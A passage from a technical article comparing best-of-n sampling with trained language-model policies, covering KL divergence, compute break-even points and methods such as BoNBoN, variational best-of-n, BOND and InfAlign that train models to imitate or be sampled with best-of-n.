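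On the chart this model looks very inefficient, although it differs from best-of-4 only in a stock opening phrase. Gao and colleagues warn against comparing methods by KL, both because models can drift like this in directions unrelated to reward and because a small but well-aimed change can alter behaviour substantially while adding little KL.

Policies with the same KL can also differ in their side effects. Best-of-16 has a KL of at most 1.84 nats and can make a one-in-a-million response at most 16 times as likely. A trained model at 1.84 nats could give that response about one time in six, though nothing suggests that training usually does this.

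Best-of-n also benefits from its advantage per nat only where drawing enough samples is practical. It would need about 60,000 samples to reach 10 nats, as reinforcement learning routinely does, and it is less computationally efficient at large divergences, according to OpenAI's post. Moving further from the reference policy can be worthwhile, since reinforcement learning peaked at a higher true reward in Gao's experiments.

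KL is still useful for comparing different values of n, or different checkpoints from one training run. An operator choosing between sampling and training learns more from the win rate under an independent judge, the cost per prompt, and direct measurements of length, refusals and rare failures.

### When training pays for itself

Suppose a trained model and best-of-n are equally good. If training costs C, generating a response costs g and scoring one costs s, then training becomes cheaper after

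C / [(n − 1)g + ns]

prompts. Both methods need the same preference data and reward model, so those costs cancel, except that ordinary DPO saves the cost of the reward model.

AlpacaFarm reports timings for a 7-billion-parameter model on a machine with eight A100 GPUs. PPO reached its best performance in under two hours (16 GPU-hours, or 57,600 GPU-seconds). Generating 16 responses to each of 20,000 prompts took about four hours, which is 5.76 GPU-seconds per prompt, or 0.36 per response. Best-of-16 therefore uses 5.4 more GPU-seconds per prompt than generating one response with the PPO model. Ignoring scoring, best-of-16 has used more total compute than PPO, including PPO's training, after 57,600/5.4 ≈ 10,700 prompts.

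At an assumed $2 per GPU-hour, a million prompts would cost $3,200 with best-of-16 and $232 with PPO, including $32 for training. The human win rates also favoured PPO in this comparison.

The same calculation for two other systems gives larger numbers:

| Trained system | Training cost | Extra cost of best-of-16 per prompt | Prompts to break even |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA 7B with PPO | 16 GPU-hours | 5.4 GPU-seconds | 10,700 |
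| Tülu 3 8B with DPO | 1.75 × 10¹⁹ operations | 2.5 × 10¹⁴ operations | 71,000 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with reinforcement learning | 1,000 GPU-hours | 27 GPU-seconds | 134,000 |

The figure for Tülu's training compute comes from *Sample, Don't Search*. The compute per prompt is a rough estimate that assumes 500-token responses, a reward model of the same size, and two operations per parameter per token. Bhatnagar gives the break-even figure for images per 1,000 GPU-hours of training.

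A service with a million requests a day would pass all three thresholds within four hours. Someone who needs a few thousand good responses for an experiment would do better to sample.

These figures are for one successful training run. If the operator needs ten runs to find good settings, the threshold for the LLaMA model rises to about 107,000 prompts. The threshold is also higher for smaller n. Best-of-4 needs only three extra responses per prompt, so PPO's threshold would be about 53,000 prompts even with a single run.

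The count of requests needed to recover the training cost starts again whenever the operator retrains. A company that updates its reward model every week has to recover that cost every week, and one that trains a separate model for each customer has to recover each model's cost from that customer's requests alone. At 500 requests per customer per week, recovering the LLaMA model's training cost would take about five months, so best-of-16 would be cheaper for any customer whose preferences changed sooner.

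## Training a model to imitate best-of-n or to be sampled with it

An operator who wants responses like those from best-of-16 without drawing sixteen samples per request can train a model to produce them in one attempt. If the operator instead plans to keep drawing several samples and selecting one, the best response matters more than the typical one. An imitator should rarely write anything that selection would have rejected, whereas a model trained for later selection can produce some bad responses if it also produces more excellent ones. *An Energy-Based Perspective on Machine Learning* (2026), a survey, treats the two as separate kinds of training.

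### Fine-tuning on the winners

The simplest way to imitate best-of-n is to run it on a large set of training prompts and fine-tune the model on the winning responses. Touvron, Martin and colleagues used this method in training Meta's chat models (*Llama 2*, 2023). *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) describes a similar step, in which a reward model picks the best of 10 to 30 outputs per prompt.

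With unlimited data, fine-tuning on winners would reproduce the best-of-n distribution exactly, because it minimises KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾ ‖ π), the divergence of best-of-n from the trained model π. In practice, Gui and colleagues found that it improved only marginally on the reference policy. In *Variational Best-of-N Alignment*, Amini, Vieira and colleagues (2024) also found that this fine-tuning gave a poor trade-off between reward and KL divergence.

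One reason is that the method discards the n − 1 losing responses. Another is that selection accounts for very little of the training loss. On best-of-8 winners, the reference policy's average loss exceeds the lowest possible loss by the KL divergence, which is at most 1.2 nats. A 200-token response with a typical probability of 0.8 per token has a total loss of about 45 nats, so less than 3 per cent of the loss reflects the difference between a winner and an ordinary response, and the rest is noise from the wording.

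### BoNBoN: learning from the best and the worst

Gui and colleagues' method, BoNBoN, also uses the lowest-scoring of the n responses. It relies on a fact about how far best-of-n separates the two. For continuous rewards, best-of-n multiplies a response's probability by n Qⁿ⁻¹, where Q is the response's reward quantile. The average of log Q is −1/n for the best of n draws and −(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/n) for the worst. The average gap between their log-ratios is therefore

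(n − 1)(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(n − 1)) = 1/(2β*ₙ),

which defines the constant β*ₙ. At n = 8 the gap is 18.1 nats and β*ₙ is about 0.028.

For each prompt, the BoNBoN loss is

α [ −log π(y_best|x) ] + (1 − α) [ h − 1/(2β*ₙ) ]²,

where h = log[π(y_best|x)/π_ref(y_best|x)] − log[π(y_worst|x)/π_ref(y_worst|x)].

The second term is the IPO loss, with a derived constant in place of a tuned one. A model trained on this term alone can make both responses less likely, as long as the worst one's probability falls more. Gui and colleagues found that the lost probability tended to go to very long responses. The first term prevents this by keeping the best response likely. They set α to 0.005, which made the two terms contribute about equally.

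Best-of-n minimises the first term but not quite the second, although the paper says it minimises both. The second term has the same target gap for every pair, while the gap under best-of-n varies. At n = 2, the policy that minimises the second term is the reference policy tilted by exp(2Q). Its win rate is 65.7 per cent at a KL divergence of 0.15 nats, compared with 66.7 per cent at 0.19 nats for best-of-2, so the practical difference at n = 2 is small.

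The main experiment used Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, on single-turn dialogues from Anthropic's data. After dropping long responses, the researchers had 106,754 training dialogues. They fine-tuned the model on the preferred responses and drew eight responses to each prompt. They used an off-the-shelf reward model to rank these responses and to relabel the original human comparisons. They then trained DPO and IPO models at several penalty strengths, both on the original pairs and on the best-and-worst pairs used for BoNBoN.

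BoNBoN reached a win rate of around 85 per cent, close to the 88.9 per cent that the formula gives for best-of-8. DPO and IPO could match it, but only with much longer responses, in some cases nearly twice the original length. This change did not show up in the estimated KL divergence, which is plausible because shifting the average length by one standard deviation can add as little as half a nat.

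The same reward model chose the training pairs and judged the results, so 85 per cent is a proxy win rate and only weak evidence about human preferences. The finding about length is more useful, and it doesn't depend on the judge. The derived β*ₙ also performed well compared with other values, so the operator doesn't have to search for a good one.

### Variational best-of-n

Amini and colleagues minimise the divergence in the other direction, KL(π ‖ π⁽ⁿ⁾). For continuous rewards, this equals

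KL(π ‖ π_ref) − (n − 1) E_{y∼π} [ log Q(y) ] − log n.

Minimising it is the usual KL-regularised problem with log Q as the reward and β = 1/(n − 1), so the model can be trained with PPO. Because n appears only as a number in the loss, training towards best-of-100 takes no more samples than training towards best-of-10.

Sampling is instead needed to estimate Q. Before training, the researchers drew M responses per prompt from the reference policy and estimated Q(y) as the fraction that scored below y. On 5,000 movie-review prompts, estimates from 250 responses never differed significantly from estimates from 600. Even M = 32, which took ten minutes on one GPU, gave competitive results at n = 10.

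Sessa and colleagues point out that a larger n needs more accurate quantile estimates. Estimating a quantile of 1 for a response whose true quantile is 0.99 inflates its weight by 7 per cent at n = 8 and by a factor of 2.7 at n = 100.

In the first test, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-2 to write positive movie reviews, using each method at many settings and a sentiment classifier as the reward. Of all the resulting models, they picked out those that no other model beat on both win rate and KL divergence. Variational best-of-n produced 50 per cent of these, DPO 42 per cent, and PPO and BoNBoN 4 per cent each. When they used average reward instead of win rate, PPO's share rose to 33 per cent and DPO's fell to 10 per cent. Best-of-n sampling itself did better than all the fine-tuning methods.

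The second test, on Reddit summaries, is better evidence because its judge was a separate, larger reward model. With n = 100, variational best-of-n clearly beat PPO at sampling temperatures of 0.25 and 0.5 and roughly matched it at 0.75 and 1. Best-of-n again came first at every temperature.

### BOND and repeated distillation

Training a model π to minimise KL(π⁽ⁿ⁾ ‖ π) penalises it for missing responses that best-of-n would return, so it may spread its probability too widely. Minimising the reverse divergence, KL(π ‖ π⁽ⁿ⁾), penalises responses that best-of-n would avoid, and the model may concentrate on a few safe ones. BOND (Sessa et al.) minimises a weighted average of the two, known as the Jeffreys divergence. Its training therefore combines ordinary fine-tuning on best-of-n winners with reinforcement learning that uses a reward based on estimated quantiles.

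The experiments used a T5 model to summarize news, with n = 8 and 16 samples per prompt to estimate the quantiles. Weighting the two divergences equally reduced both. It also raised the reward quantile about as much as minimizing KL(π ‖ π⁽ⁿ⁾) alone, and much more than fine-tuning on winners alone.

A single round of distillation can at best match best-of-n from the starting model. BOND can go further by repeating the process, because best-of-2 applied to a best-of-2 policy is equivalent to best-of-4 from the starting model. Ten perfect rounds would give best-of-1,024, at a KL divergence of 5.9 nats from the starting model, without comparing more than two responses at once.

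J-BOND, the practical version of BOND, replaces separate rounds with an *anchor*, a copy of the model whose weights slowly follow those of the model in training. For each prompt, it draws one response from the model and two from the anchor. It fine-tunes the model on the better anchor response, and gives the model's own response a reward of −log 16 if it scores below both anchor responses and zero otherwise. If the model's response is at quantile Q of the anchor's distribution, its average reward is −(1 − Q)² log 16. This equals log Q at the median, where Q = ½, so two anchor samples give a crude but usable substitute for the full estimate of log Q.

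On Gemma 7B, J-BOND had a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than REINFORCE, a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm, at any of four penalty strengths. Google also used J-BOND to train the Gemma 1.1 models. Sessa and colleagues consider it an advantage that the operator doesn't have to choose n or β in advance. But the reward and the KL divergence both keep rising during training, so the operator has to decide when to stop instead. If the reward model is imperfect, the operator needs the same held-out judgements to make that decision as to choose n.

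*Faster WIND* (2024) shows that repeating best-of-n distillation indefinitely leads to the Nash equilibrium of a game in which two policies compete on the logarithm of the expected win rate. The paper's algorithm is designed to reach a similar policy with less sampling, and its results were competitive with J-BOND's or better.

### Why later selection changes the best policy

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) argue in *InfAlign* that if the trained model will be run with best-of-4, the relevant measure is the *inference-time win rate*, which applies best-of-4 to both the trained model and the reference policy before comparing them. A policy that is optimal when sampled once is generally not optimal by this measure.

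The table compares three policies that each have a KL divergence of 0.193 nats from the reference policy before any selection. It assumes a calibrated reward and a judge who agrees with that reward. The third policy raises the probability of the top tenth of responses from 10 to 33 per cent and scales down the probabilities of all other responses by the same factor.

| Trained policy | Win rate, one sample each | Win rate, best-of-4 each |
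|---|---|---|
| Perfect imitation of best-of-2 | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Optimal tilt for one sample | 67.6% | 70.7% |
| Top tenth made more likely | 61.4% | 74.5% |

The third policy is the worst of the three for a single sample, because it still writes many poor responses. Best-of-4 discards most of those and benefits from the policy's higher chance of writing an excellent response. Part of the gain from imitating best-of-2 perfectly is wasted, because it comes from avoiding bad responses that best-of-4 would have discarded anyway.

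Balashankar and colleagues prove that some transformed reward always makes the standard KL-regularised problem give the right policy. The transformed reward of a response is the rate at which the inference-time win rate rises as that response becomes more likely. For best-of-n it is

Φ(u) = −n² ∫ᵤ¹ F(v)ⁿ⁻¹ vⁿ⁻¹ dv,

where u is the response's quantile under the reference policy and F(v) is the probability that the trained policy's response falls below quantile v. The slope of Φ shows what matters. When training starts, F(v) = v, and at n = 4 the slope is 16u⁶. An improvement at the very top is worth 64 times as much as one at the median. By contrast, log Q, the reward behind best-of-n imitation, is twice as steep at the median as at the top.

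F depends on the policy being trained, so an exact solution would have to update the reward and the policy in turn, which is impractical for a large model. The researchers' method, InfAlign-CTRL, uses a fixed approximation:

1. Draw 100 responses per training prompt from the reference policy and convert each reward to its quantile u among them.
2. Replace u with e^(tu), where t = 10 suits best-of-4 and t = 5 suits best-of-2.
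3. Train with PPO on the transformed reward.

The first step makes rewards comparable between prompts. The relationship between reward and rank differed widely across the ten helpfulness prompts the researchers plotted. The first step also makes the second easy to tune. For continuous rewards, the win rate and KL divergence of the ideal solution depend only on the transformation, so the operator can choose t by calculation before training.

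A negative t covers the opposite case, in which an attacker repeats a harmful request and keeps the worst reply. The reward −e^(−10u) rises fastest when u is low, so training concentrates on removing the worst responses.

The experiments trained PaLM 2-S on Anthropic's dialogues and Reddit summaries, and compared InfAlign-CTRL with ordinary PPO, IPO, BoNBoN and BOND. Win rates were based on a larger model's reward scores. At similar KL divergence, InfAlign-CTRL raised the best-of-4 win rate over the best of these methods by up to 3 per cent on helpfulness and up to 8 per cent on summaries. On harmlessness, it raised the win rate by up to 5 per cent when both models returned the worst of four responses. InfAlign-CTRL still led at n = 32 with either the best-of-2 or the best-of-4 settings.

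These are the largest gains along each curve, so a typical gain on dialogue is probably smaller. The judge matched about 77 per cent of human labels and was trained on the same datasets as the reward model, so the two may share some errors. Shared errors matter more than usual here because both the transformation and the later selection depend on how the reward model ranks the very best responses, where Bai and colleagues found their reward models least accurate.

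Calibration alone, without the exponential, also gave a better single-sample trade-off than BoNBoN, BOND or IPO on both halves of the dialogue data. This doesn't settle which imitation method is best, because Amini's group and Gui's group each ranked their own method first, variational best-of-n and BoNBoN respectively.

These plots show the KL divergence of the trained model before selection. After selection, the responses from the third policy in the table are 1.52 nats from the reference policy. Adding the separate figures for training (0.19) and best-of-4 (0.64) underestimates the total, as it does for Mudgal's combination of DPO and selection.

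### Best-of-n-aware fine-tuning

The argument is easier to see when answers are either right or wrong. If one attempt succeeds with probability p, at least one of n attempts succeeds with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. A small increase in p raises that probability by n(1 − p)ⁿ⁻¹ times as much. At n = 32, this factor is 23 for a problem the model solves 1 per cent of the time and practically zero for one it solves half the time, whereas ordinary training gives both problems the same weight.

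In *Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models*, Chow, Tennenholtz and colleagues (2024) developed supervised and reinforcement-learning methods that train the best-of-n policy directly. Their method for right-or-wrong rewards gives the most weight to correct answers to hard problems. For graded rewards, they draw training responses from the best-of-n policy itself, which takes many more samples.

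"Inference-Aware Fine-Tuning for Best-of-N Sampling in Large Language Models" reports two gains from training Gemma 2B on the MATH benchmark, each from a different training run. Training with a learned verifier as the selector raised the accuracy of the verifier's best-of-32 picks from 26.8 to 30.8 per cent, but hardly changed how often a correct answer was available. Training on true correctness raised the share of problems with at least one correct answer among 32 samples from 60 to 67 per cent, but did much less for the verifier's picks. An operator therefore has to decide before training which selector the model will be used with.

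Training for best-of-n with n = 32 also raised single-sample accuracy from 22 to 26 per cent, so training a model for best-of-n need not make its single responses worse. On programming problems, best-of-n training raised the share solved within 16 attempts from 61.6 to 67.1 per cent, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it to 59.8 per cent.

*The Best of N Worlds* reports the same harm from ordinary training. Reinforcement learning raised a 7-billion-parameter coding model's single-attempt success from 21.1 to 25.7 per cent, but lowered its success within 128 attempts from 54.1 to 51.6 per cent. The paper's remedy works with graded rewards, such as the fraction of tests passed. It takes the highest reward in each subset of k responses from a batch and averages these over all subsets, using the same counting argument as the WebGPT estimator. This improved the expected best-of-k reward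 by up to 3.7 points over other methods.

In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) extend the weighting to majority voting and other selection rules. For best-of-n, each response's weight is n times the (n − 1)th power of the fraction of the batch that scores below it. On MATH, training a model to succeed at least once in 64 attempts raised its rate of doing so from 59.8 to 67.6 per cent, but lowered its single-attempt success rate from 15.8 to 13.5 per cent. They tested their best-of-n version only on models that generate proteins.

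*Inference-Aware Meta-Alignment of LLMs via Non-Linear GRPO* (2026) tested dialogue by training a version of Alpaca 7B on Anthropic's prompts. The training maximised a weighted sum of two best-of-4 rewards, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness, with a target KL divergence of only 0.1 nats. The trained model's responses struck different balances between the two goals, so later selection could find high-scoring ones for either. A model that imitated a single best-of-n policy would lack this variety.

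### What imitation gives up

An imitator is trained for one reward model and one value of n, and changing either means retraining it. It therefore makes sense to run best-of-n first, choose n from held-out judgements, and only then train the imitator. If the reward model's errors make best-of-64 worse than best-of-16, a good imitation of best-of-64 will be worse too. J-BOND partly avoids the need to retrain for a different n, because checkpoints saved during training approximate best-of-n for a range of values.

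The operator of a model trained to be sampled with best-of-n can still choose n for each request. In Balashankar's and Chow's experiments, the gains carried over to values of n other than the one used in training. Chow's results with the verifier suggest that changing the selector is riskier.

The known upper bound on best-of-n's KL divergence from the reference policy also does not apply to a model trained to imitate it. The model only approximates best-of-n, so its divergence has to be estimated from samples, as for any trained model.

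The imitator also loses best-of-n's limit on rare failures. A model with a KL divergence of 0.1 nats from best-of-16 could return a response up to 1.7 per cent of the time when the reference policy returns it once in a million samples. None of these experiments tested for this, so an evaluator would need to check the imitator's own responses to rule it out.
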